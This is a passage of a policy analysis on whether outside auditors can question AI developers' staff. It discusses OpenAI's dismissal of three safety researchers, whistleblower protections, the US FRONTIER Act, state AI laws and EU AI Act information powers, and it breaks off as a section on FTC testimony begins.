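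Finally, the auditor asks whether anyone objected to the conclusion. This may be the most uncomfortable question for the company, but it is also the one the company has the weakest confidentiality grounds for refusing to answer. An objection to a test result is rarely a trade secret, and it does not become privileged just because a lawyer was present. The company can waive the confidentiality terms of the employment agreement, and the engineer can leave out the objector's name if asked to. If the company still refuses, the auditor should be free to publish the refusal.

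## What protects staff who answer?

A written waiver lets an engineer talk to an auditor, but it doesn't stop the company from dismissing the engineer for it. In California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, most employment is "at will", which means an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. An engineer therefore needs to know whether the law forbids dismissing people for talking to an outside evaluator. The question became urgent in autumn 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom say the company objected to their contact with outside groups.

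### How OpenAI dismissed three researchers

Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for the METR and Redwood researchers who studied the Hugging Face hack. The scope of that inquiry caused friction inside OpenAI, according to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Mia Glaese, the vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property. Korbak says he argued internally that METR would not get enough access. He messaged Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood, on both OpenAI's internal Slack and Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

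Mikita Balesni also worked on the Hugging Face investigation. By August he and some colleagues had drafted a proposal that AI companies agree not to build models whose reasoning humans can't read. It resembled one Greenblatt had written. Balesni says OpenAI authorized him to discuss the subject with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing his draft. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher, had signed a public letter that summer calling for an international effort to slow AI development.

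On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist called the report "confused", but within weeks the company was investigating a leak. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. According to Balesni, the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' Signal chats with him. Some of them had set those chats to delete messages automatically. A week later, OpenAI dismissed all three in simultaneous meetings. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story on October 1. Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'* quotes Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, as saying that it looked as if OpenAI was "firing whistleblowers".

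The three give different accounts of what OpenAI told them. Korbak wrote that the company told him in conversation, not in writing, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, and gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). Balesni wrote that the company said in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he was speaking too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

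Wang, who was not an evaluator, says OpenAI told her she was dismissed for accessing an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and never acted on her request to remove it. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, but OpenAI has not publicly explained what the problem was.

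OpenAI says that all three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that it did not fire them for raising safety concerns. It told NPR that they had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group. Its research leaders said in an October 9 statement that the investigation had found a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined" in the researchers' open letter (reproduced in Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). They declined to discuss individual cases.

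The disappearing messages are hard to interpret. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders cited them as a reason for the dismissals. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for this use, but that using it was not the only reason. Korbak calls automatic deletion a basic security practice in Silicon Valley. It could also hide a leak, and neither side can use the deleted messages to show what was said. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies giving confidential information to The Information. All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI.

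The two sides disagree about whether confidential information left the company, whether its rules were clear, and why it acted. OpenAI has published too little for outsiders to settle these questions or tell a justified dismissal from a pretext. It may have good reasons for withholding more, such as the researchers' privacy or the risk of a lawsuit.

OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. According to *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, its main official reason was a leak in a brainstorming document that he had shared with outside researchers six months earlier. Aschenbrenner says the company told him that it would have given him only a warning if he had not also written a memo about its security. The dispute may affect how current staff interpret the 2026 dismissals, but it isn't evidence of what happened that year.

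### The open letter and what followed

On October 8, the three published a letter to members of OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They wrote that they had acted within the company's working norms and had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. They also wrote that the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and that staff worked out internal policies as it went along. If so, Korbak could have broken a rule nobody had explained to him, but OpenAI insists the policies were clear.

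The researchers asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside auditors, to preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and to keep letting its safety staff talk openly with outside experts. OpenAI said it strongly agreed. The researchers also asked for clear rules on how employees may work with outside safety organizations, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are", as quoted by thezvi. This last request may be the most useful to auditors, since an employee who can't tell which conversations are safe has good reason to avoid all of them.

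Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties. He has an interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff on the subject. Still, employees could reasonably become more cautious whichever side is right, because OpenAI dismissed the person whose job was to talk to METR and they don't know what he is supposed to have done wrong.

On October 29, Casar and 19 other House Democrats sent OpenAI 11 sets of questions, with answers due by November 13. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the lawmakers asked what the three dismissed employees had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising concerns, including staff who had talked to safety groups. The lawmakers cited a New York Times report of the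 kind of warning an auditor would want to hear. It said that two other employees had told executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests.

OpenAI continued working with METR, although the researchers had feared it would pull out. They consider the terms of OpenAI's November agreements a retreat from Sam Altman's promise of employee-like access. Balesni recalled that outside auditors were still negotiating over small improvements in access the week he left. He asked colleagues why this was necessary after Altman's promise, and says nobody had a good answer.

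### Which reports the law protects

The House Democrats called the three "apparent whistleblowers". Whether the law treats someone as a whistleblower depends on what they disclosed and to whom. The table lists five laws and bills that an AI developer's employee might rely on.

| Law and status | Whom it covers | What they may disclose | To whom | Does a private auditor count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
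| California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Information they reasonably believe shows a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem | No |
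| AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a US bill introduced in May 2025 | Employees and independent contractors | AI security vulnerabilities, violations of federal law involving AI, and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, a supervisor, or someone working for the employer who can investigate | Not by name, and probably only if the auditor works for the employer |
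| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has applied to the AI Act since August 2, 2026 | Current and former workers, contractors, job applicants and others who learn of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act, including reasonable suspicions | The company's internal reporting channel, a public authority or, in limited cases, the public | Only if the company has appointed the auditor to run its internal channel |
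| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011 | Anyone | Possible violations of securities law | SEC staff | No |
| Immunity in the US Defend Trade Secrets Act, in force since 2016 | Any individual | Trade secrets, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | A government official or a lawyer, in confidence, or a court under seal | No |

SB 53 is the closest fit because it was written for staff who assess serious risks. An engineer who runs cybersecurity evaluations would probably qualify, but a contractor doing the same work would not. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Many weaknesses in an evaluation fall well short of that. Reporting one might still be protected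 if the employee reasonably believed that the developer had broken SB 53, for instance by making a materially misleading statement about catastrophic risk.

SB 53 protects staff who raise a problem with their managers, but it does not cover telling METR about it, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. Korbak says he warned colleagues for months that they were losing the ability to monitor their agents' thinking, and he believes OpenAI dismissed him for it. If he sued, those internal warnings would support his case better than anything he told METR. He would have to show that protected warnings contributed to his dismissal. OpenAI would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate, independent reasons.

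His contact with METR could even help OpenAI's defense. The company could argue that it would have dismissed anyone who used an unapproved channel, whatever they had said internally. When an employee reports a danger to a manager and then repeats it to an auditor, the law protects only the report to the manager.

California's older whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, protects employees in any job who report a suspected violation of law or give information to a public body conducting an investigation. A private nonprofit is not a public body, so this law leaves the same gap.

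### Where an auditor might count

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act would go further in some ways. It would cover contractors and let employees report a serious danger even if nobody had broken the law. Supporters will have to reintroduce the bill if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.

Its list of internal recipients includes a person "working for the employer" who can investigate misconduct. An employee could argue that this covers an auditor the company has hired, but the argument would be weaker for an unpaid outside evaluator like METR. Staff could therefore have less protection when they speak to a more independent auditor, even though auditors need that independence to be credible.

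Under the EU directive, a company can solve the problem itself by having an outside party run its internal reporting channel, and the directive's preamble lists auditors among the possible choices. A report to that auditor would then count as an internal report, but simply inviting an auditor to interview staff would not have that effect. An auditor running the channel would also have to keep the reporting employee's identity confidential, acknowledge the report within seven days and normally give feedback within three months.

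The directive works through the national laws of EU member states, so an engineer employed in San Francisco might struggle to use it. UK law has a similar provision that could help Google DeepMind's staff in London. If a British employer authorizes a procedure for reporting to an outsider, the Employment Rights Act 1996 treats a qualifying report made under that procedure as a report to the employer.

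The securities rule forbids companies to impede anyone from communicating with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. The SEC has applied it to privately held companies too, so being private doesn't exempt OpenAI. An engineer who thinks a misleading safety evaluation has deceived investors could tell the SEC, but the rule would not cover telling Apollo Research.

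The rule does restrict what a company can ask interviewees to sign. In 2015, the SEC fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a form used in internal investigations, which warned witnesses that they could lose their jobs for discussing the interview without the legal department's permission. The SEC knew of no case where KBR had stopped someone from contacting it, but objected to the wording. An AI developer that gives staff a confidentiality form before an audit interview should therefore state in it that they can still go to the authorities. OpenAI's employee agreements have drawn similar complaints. In 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained about the company to the SEC, and five senators asked Altman about agreements that might discourage reports to regulators, according to Whistleblowers Blog's *Following Whistleblower Disclosure Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI*.

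The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also bars listed companies from retaliating against staff who report suspected securities fraud to a federal agency, Congress, a supervisor or someone working for the employer who can investigate. TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* reported in November 2026 that Anthropic was about to list on Nasdaq, while OpenAI had ruled out going public that year. A listing would give this protection to Anthropic's staff but not OpenAI's. The Act raises the same doubt about whether an independent auditor counts as working for the employer.

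The trade-secret immunity protects people from civil and criminal liability under trade-secret law, but it does not stop an employer from dismissing them. An employee might argue that telling an auditor counts as telling the government, because the law allows disclosure to an official "either directly or indirectly". This argument could succeed if the auditor had agreed to pass the information on and the employee's only purpose was to report or investigate a suspected violation. It would be weak for an ordinary interview about test settings.

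Adding auditors to these lists would not fully solve the problem, because whistleblower laws protect reports of danger or wrongdoing, and most interview answers contain neither. For example, an engineer might mention that the team restarted a run three times. The restarts may turn out to be important only after the auditor compares them with the published score. When answering, the engineer may have no reason to believe that anyone broke a law, so the answer would not be protected even if the law listed the auditor as a recipient.

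### What a company could promise

The easiest safeguard is to expand the written confidentiality waiver into a document that gives staff full authority to speak. The document should also list the channels they can use and cover informal conversations as well as scheduled interviews. If OpenAI had given Korbak such a document, both sides would at least know whether he was allowed to use Signal. Anthropic's instructions to staff about sharing information with METR do part of this.

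Giving staff written authority to answer auditors takes a few hours of legal work. The company also gives up some control, because it can't decide after a conversation that the conversation was forbidden. It gives up more if the authority covers all evaluation staff by default, but approving people one by one would let managers leave out anyone likely to be critical.

A promise not to retaliate is more valuable to employees and a greater burden on the company. It should protect any truthful answer given within the written authority, as well as honest mistakes about the limits of that authority. OpenAI says it is already "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, so it should find protecting them easy to accept in principle. The company could still dismiss someone who deliberately leaked secrets. It could agree to give the employee and a board committee written reasons for any dismissal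 within a year after an interview. This might briefly delay a justified dismissal and add some awkward paperwork. The company would also face more lawsuits, and thin evidence might sometimes lead it to keep an employee it had good reason to dismiss.

The promise should appear in a letter to the employee as well as in the auditor's contract, because an employee may be unable to enforce a contract between two other parties. A law would be stronger, since a company could not leave it out of the next agreement. US aviation law already bans manufacturers from interfering with employees who do certification work on the regulator's behalf. An AI law could similarly protect employees who truthfully answer any auditor the developer has let in, even if their answers reveal no violation.

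Anonymity protects staff who aren't reassured by a promise. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published a letter in June 2024 asking AI companies not to retaliate against people who publicly share risk-related confidential information after other processes have failed. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with a suitable independent organization, which could be an auditor. A company can't offer anonymity if it approves each interviewee, as OpenAI does in its pilot with Apollo. The auditor would have to choose from a full staff list and interview more people than it needs, so that no one stands out. This would take more staff time, and managers would find it harder to answer a criticism without knowing who made it.

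Some employees will also need their own lawyer, because the company's lawyers represent the company and may have to advise it on whether to dismiss the employee. The company should pay for a lawyer the employee chooses, and give the employee written permission to discuss confidential material with that lawyer. Permission is needed because the trade-secret immunity covers conversations with a lawyer only if they concern a suspected violation. If ten interviewees each had three hours of advice at an assumed $1,000 an hour, the bill would be $30,000. That is a small fraction of the value of the free model use OpenAI gave the Hugging Face team, so cost is unlikely to be the main objection. Companies may worry more that an independent lawyer will tell staff to say less, or to go to a regulator.

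A record of each conversation would protect both the employee and the company. It could list the date, the subjects covered and any documents shown, and the employee could correct it before it became final. If the company suspected a leak, it could use the record as evidence, and so could an employee who was wrongly suspected. The record would not help if people also talked informally, and someone suing the company might be able to obtain it.

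A record that managers can read at any time would defeat the purpose of anonymity. The auditor could give the company a list of the topics discussed, without names, and leave the full record with an outside custodian. If the company suspected a leak, it would have to describe the information it thought had leaked and persuade a board committee to let the custodian search the record for it. This would be slower than asking employees to unlock their phones, and a company worried about losing its most valuable secrets might find the delay hard to accept.

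## Do AI laws and bills let auditors question staff?

As of December 5, 2026, no AI law in force in the United States or the European Union clearly requires a developer to let an outside auditor question its staff. An Illinois law will require yearly audits from 2028, but published summaries of it don't mention interviews. The clearest requirement is in a U.S. House of Representatives bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It would require companies to give auditors access to "personnel", among other things, and a company that refused could be fined up to $1 million a day.

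Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill as H.R. 9925 on July 23, 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors and shows that the House referred the bill to two committees the same day. Tam's *United States*, a summary of frontier AI rules, reports that no federal bill of this kind had become law by late November. Like the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, the bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first.

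### Two kinds of audit in the FRONTIER Act

The bill's audit duties depend on a company's size. A "large" frontier developer has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, over the previous three years, has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion.

Under section 4(c), every large developer would have to hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it had followed its own published safety framework. Under section 5, a very large developer would also have to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) licensed by the Commerce Department. The IVO would judge whether the framework, the company's governance and its safeguards were good enough, and would report at least every six months. Under the bill, they would be good enough if a model's expected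 benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk.

The two audits would lead to different interviews. For example, a compliance auditor reviewing Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 would mainly want to know whether Anthropic's framework allowed such a survey and whether staff had followed the procedure. An IVO could ask whether 16 opinions were adequate evidence, and would have more reason to talk to the people who gave them.

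The compliance auditor would receive "timely access to all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the audit. Section 5 requires the company to give an IVO similar access "upon request", which suggests that the IVO decides whom to ask for. In OpenAI's pilot with Apollo Research, by contrast, OpenAI selects the employees.

Both duties cover only what is "reasonably necessary", so a company could argue that a manager's account was sufficient. That argument would be fairly strong if the logs already contained the answer, but weak if the IVO wanted to know why an engineer had restarted a test and nobody had recorded the reason. The bill also doesn't specify whether a company lawyer may sit in on an interview, or whether contractors and former employees count as personnel.

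A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could answer some of these questions. The bill gives this official 180 days to write rules for IVOs, including minimum requirements for their assessments. Those requirements could include private interviews. The bill does not call for such minimums for the compliance audit.

The company could also impose security measures on both auditors, which for the compliance audit may include restrictions on taking notes. Such restrictions make some sense when an auditor is reading a description of a model's architecture, but an auditor who interviews ten people without notes will struggle to compare their answers. The limits on an IVO must be reasonable and "narrowly tailored" to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, so a company would find it hard to defend a ban on writing down who had objected to a test result.

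### If the company refuses an interview

Suppose an IVO asks to speak to the engineer who ran a cybersecurity test, and the company offers only the engineer's manager. If this limitation is material, the IVO must describe it in its report. The report goes to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company can't remove the description before the government sees it.

The company must then publish the report within 30 days. It may redact trade secrets and a few other kinds of sensitive information, but the fact that it withheld an engineer from questioning would rarely qualify. If a federal or participating state official thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary can review it. These terms are much stronger than those METR accepted for its Frontier Risk Report.

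The IVO may also refer the refusal to the US Attorney General and to state attorneys general who have opted in. They could sue for a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counting as a separate violation. They could also seek an injunction (a court order) requiring the company to comply.

The maximum fine would hurt developers that spend less on AI much more than those that spend more. A fine of $1 million a day would add about 11% to the daily spending of a developer that spends $10 billion on AI over three years (about $9 million a day). It would more than double the daily spending of a developer that spends $1 billion over the same period (about $0.9 million a day). The bill doesn't specify whether withholding three engineers counts as one violation or three.

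For a very large developer, the injunction may therefore be the greater threat, since a company that disobeys a court order risks contempt. But a prosecutor would have to decide that the interview justified a lawsuit, and the case could easily last longer than the six months between reports. The IVO would probably get faster results by warning the company that the upcoming report would describe the refusal.

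The compliance auditor would have less leverage. The same maximum fine applies, but the bill gives this auditor no express power to refer violations and no express duty to report limits on its access. The auditor must describe its methods and the kind of information it reviewed, so a careful reader might be able to tell if it interviewed no one. A very large developer's IVO might not be able to refer these violations instead, because its referral power covers only section 5.

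### What the engineer would owe

Under the bill, the engineer would have no duty to the auditor. The company must provide access, and it could order the engineer to attend and discipline them for refusing. The bill does not specify whether the company would have met its duty if the engineer attended but stayed silent. The company could claim that it had granted access, while a prosecutor could reply that access to a silent witness is useless.

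Neither auditor could issue a subpoena or put anyone under oath, and the bill sets no penalty for an employee who refuses to answer or misleads an auditor. By contrast, anyone who willfully violates an emergency order to halt a dangerous model could face up to ten years in prison under the bill.

The FRONTIER Act also restricts false statements, but only in certain documents, so these restrictions don't cover an engineer's spoken answers. A developer may not knowingly mislead the public in the report it publishes with a new model, or make a material misrepresentation in its formal response to an IVO's findings. An IVO may not knowingly misrepresent anything material in its own reports.

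A prosecutor might instead use the general federal law against false statements, which covers matters within a federal agency's jurisdiction, but would have to persuade a court that it applied to a conversation between two private parties. The argument would be stronger for statements made to an IVO, which holds a federal license and reports to the government, than for statements made to a compliance auditor.

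The bill requires the lead compliance auditor to certify the results and the IVO's lead partner to certify that the report is accurate and omits nothing material, but nobody at the developer has to sign the evaluation that the auditors are checking. The IVO partner would have a personal reason to insist on interviews, since it is risky to certify that nothing material is missing after speaking only to people the company put forward. The IVO could also lose its license if it failed to identify inadequate safeguards in models it had verified.

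Engineers would have reasons to be careful too. An IVO must keep the materials that support its report for at least five years, and the Under Secretary and the Attorney General can ask to see them. Those materials would presumably include interview notes, so what an engineer tells a private IVO may reach the Justice Department. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary can suspend the model.

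The bill gives staff no whistleblower protection. An earlier draft from June 2026, the Great American AI Act, included some, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

### The word missing from the sponsors' summary

Rep. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is one of the bill's lead sponsors. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* describes an IVO's access under section 5 as covering "unredacted materials, records, and assessments at any time". That description does not mention personnel, and the description of section 4 does not mention access.

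If the bill became law, courts would apply its text, so the omission would not cancel the duty. The omission could still matter while Congress considers the bill, because many people will read the three-page summary instead of the 74-page bill. They could easily conclude that the bill provides for a review of documents only, and might not notice if a committee later deleted the word from the bill.

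The bill's mention of personnel is probably deliberate. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reported that the June draft would have given auditors full access to records, personnel and systems. The sponsors rewrote much of the draft between June and July but kept personnel on the list.

### Anthropic's draft bill

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the outcome. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department. The department could halt the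 model only by persuading a federal judge.

Anthropic's draft would make an audit compulsory, but it is less clear whether staff would have to take part. The published summaries describe evaluations and reporting deadlines but don't mention interviews. Charlie Bullock, a researcher at the Institute for Law & AI, thought the draft had better provisions on auditors' access to information than the FRONTIER Act. He also called the access provision "a little undercooked" and said it had Fourth Amendment problems, in comments quoted in thezvi's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

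The Fourth Amendment protects companies as well as individuals against unreasonable searches. When the government demands to inspect a business's records, courts often expect the business to have a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The FRONTIER Act gives companies some chance to object because a prosecutor has to sue to collect a fine, although daily penalties could build up while the company argued its case. A bill that let evaluators demand access without letting the company contest it would be more vulnerable to a Fourth Amendment challenge.

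Bullock also objected that Anthropic's evaluators would need no government license. He expected them to compete for business by offering developers the cheapest and "least bothersome" audits. Interviews would be an obvious cut, because they take engineers' time and can produce awkward answers. The same criticism applies to the FRONTIER Act's yearly compliance audit, which doesn't require a licensed auditor either.

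Anthropic did not present the draft as final. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the company planned to propose requirements for independent evaluators based on its own experience with them. He added that it was considering how to prevent "evaluator shopping", where a developer looks for the most lenient assessor (quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*). Anthropic has already given METR employee-like access, so it could reasonably propose that the law require its competitors to provide access to staff too.

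On October 20, Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also said, after criticism from safety advocates, that it would revise the draft's limits on state laws. On November 5, Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) still described the draft as early and private.

### California, New York and Illinois

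California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and the results of their catastrophic risk assessments, but it doesn't require an audit. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement in response to opposition, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the law therefore "lacks verification".

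SB 53 could still help auditors indirectly, because it holds developers to their own commitments. If a company's published framework promised that evaluators could interview staff, breaking that promise might violate the law. No company has to make the promise, though, and a cautious legal team might advise against it because of that legal risk.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it, and the amendment, signed in March 2026, brought it closely into line with SB 53, as IAPP's *The new frontier* explains. Neither law requires audits. When Illinois passed its law in July, no other US jurisdiction required an independent audit of AI developers' safety practices, according to Dunne's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026).

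The Illinois law, SB 315, is the strongest of the three on this point. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026. Starting in 2028, an outside auditor must report each year on whether a developer has followed its own safety framework, a requirement much like the FRONTIER Act's compliance audit. The descriptions of the law by Dunne, by Tam and in *Newsom's big AI swings put 2028 in focus* (2026), an Axios story republished by Ya Libnan, do not mention a duty to make staff available. An auditor would have trouble checking whether people had followed a procedure without talking to any of them, but a company could still insist on answering in writing unless the law prevented it.

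*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, argues that regulation should start with mandatory transparency because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write a particular cybersecurity test into law, since models may soon outgrow it. But a duty to let auditors talk to whoever ran the test would work equally well after the test changed, so the argument is much weaker against requiring interviews.

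On September 9, 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, which lets the state designate IVOs, and AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors, according to CIO Dive. Sen. McNerney's office describes SB 813 as a voluntary framework that takes effect on January 1. A California IVO may therefore have the state's approval but, unlike a federal IVO under the FRONTIER Act, no right to enter a company that doesn't want it. Later in September, Newsom signed an executive order to speed up both laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, still concludes that California needs to strengthen its system for evaluating developers.

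A Massachusetts Senate bill would go further by requiring independent evaluations of the models themselves every four months. In September, Anthropic supported it and OpenAI supported a narrower version, according to Ya Libnan. Frequent tests would make a developer's scores easier to check but wouldn't necessarily give an evaluator access to the people who produced them.

The FRONTIER Act could cancel many of these state requirements. Section 9 would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers concerning outside audits, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk. According to the sponsors' summary, the section is aimed at laws such as SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315.

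This might be a good trade for questioning staff, because developers would face a federal audit that expressly covers personnel instead of an Illinois audit with no well-publicized right to interviews. The trade would look worse if Congress removed the word "personnel" but kept section 9, because the states could not restore it. In *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), Bullock made a broader complaint about the June draft. He called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but judged it harmful overall because it overrode so many state laws.

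### The European Union's information requests

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission strong, direct powers to obtain information from companies that provide general-purpose AI models. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce those powers with fines. However, they don't include a right to question a particular engineer.

Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the documentation that the Act requires a provider to keep and any other information it needs to assess the provider's compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required and set a deadline. The provider's legal representatives answer, or its lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the provider remains responsible if the answer is incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

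This is a written question to the company, the lowest of the five levels of questioning, but the penalty is unusually large. A provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply, or gives a misleading answer, can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. A FRONTIER Act fine of a million a day would take about 20 months to reach a similar amount.

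The fine gives the company a strong incentive to check its answer. The threat of a similar fine might have prompted Anthropic to investigate sooner when METR asked about training pressure on the chain of thought, but it would not have let METR question the engineers who set up the training.

Article 92 lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model itself when the information it has received is insufficient or when it needs to investigate a systemic risk (broadly, one that could cause large-scale harm across the EU). The Commission can appoint independent experts to do this and can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an interface or other technical means. The experts could therefore rerun a developer's cybersecurity test with better tools.

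Before demanding access, the AI Office may start a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal testing and safeguards. This is the closest thing to an interview in the two articles. The company could bring the engineer who ran a test, and would be sensible to if the alternative was a formal evaluation. But the Act does not let the AI Office require a particular person to attend or put anyone under oath.

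The Commission must also adopt procedural rules for evaluations under Article 92, including how it involves independent experts. These rules can add detail to the Act, such as how to record a voluntary conversation, but they can't normally create a major duty that the Act lacks. Legislators would probably have to amend the Act to force employees to attend interviews. They could find a partial model in the EU's Digital Services Act, which expressly lets the Commission interview people who consent.

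The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, commits companies that sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test models that may pose systemic risks. A company is exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the company has searched early and can't find a qualified evaluator. The evaluators should receive adequate access, information and time. A conscientious company might take "information" to include conversations with staff, but the code does not give evaluators a right to choose whom they interview.

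European and American legislators have left similar gaps. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, identifies an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks. Those laws focus on the documents and give less attention to how an outsider would find out whether the company's staff had followed them.

### The White House accord

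The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, is voluntary. It sets no terms for evaluators' access, so a company could give evaluators only documents to review and still keep its pledge to work with them.

Anthropic and OpenAI have since given evaluators very different access to staff under the same pledge. A company that did much less than either could still say it was working with an independent evaluator.

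The accord's main advantage is speed. Companies began opening their offices to evaluators within weeks, whereas the FRONTIER Act would give a large developer at least a year after enactment before its first compliance audit. IVO assessments would probably take longer, because the government would first have to write the rules and license an organization. Until then, the accord may help an evaluator ask for an interview, but it gives the evaluator no way to compel one if the company refuses.

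### Where each text falls on the five levels

The table shows the closest level of questioning for each text as of December 5, 2026. None reaches sworn testimony.

| Text and status | Does it require an outside audit? | Must staff be available? | Closest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, section 4(c): House bill, not law | Yes, every year for large developers | Yes, where reasonably necessary | Personnel access by statute |
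| FRONTIER Act, section 5: same bill | Yes, at least every six months for very large developers | Yes, on request and where reasonably necessary | Personnel access by statute |
| Anthropic's draft bill: private draft, under revision | Yes, periodically | Not mentioned in published summaries | At least written questions to the company |
| California's SB 53: in force | No | No | None |
| California's SB 813: takes effect January 1, 2027 | No, the framework is voluntary | Only if the company agrees | Voluntary interview or personnel access by contract |
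| New York's RAISE Act: takes effect in January 2027 | No | No | None |
| Illinois's SB 315: signed, with audits from 2028 | Yes, every year | Not mentioned in published summaries | At least written questions to the company |
| EU AI Act, Article 91: in force, with fines since August 2, 2026 | No, but the Commission can demand information | No | Written questions to the company, backed by fines |
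| EU AI Act, Article 92: in force, with fines since August 2, 2026 | No, but the Commission can evaluate a model or appoint experts to do so | No | Voluntary interview, alongside compulsory access to the model |
| EU Code of Practice: voluntary | Yes for companies that sign the safety chapter, with exceptions | No | Voluntary interview or personnel access by contract |
| White House accord: voluntary, signed in September 2026 | Companies pledged to work with auditors or evaluators | Only if the company agrees | Voluntary interview or personnel access by contract |

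## Who can already compel testimony from a developer's staff?

In the United States, several public bodies and any party to a lawsuit can already make a developer's engineer answer under oath. They rely on general laws about consumer protection, investor fraud and civil procedure, so they can ask about a safety evaluation only when it bears on something they are already entitled to investigate. A private auditor can't issue a subpoena, which is a legal order to give evidence.

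Subpoenas can also take time to enforce. If the engineer refuses an agency's demand, the agency normally has to ask a judge to order compliance. The engineer usually risks a fine or jail only by defying that order.

### How the FTC takes testimony

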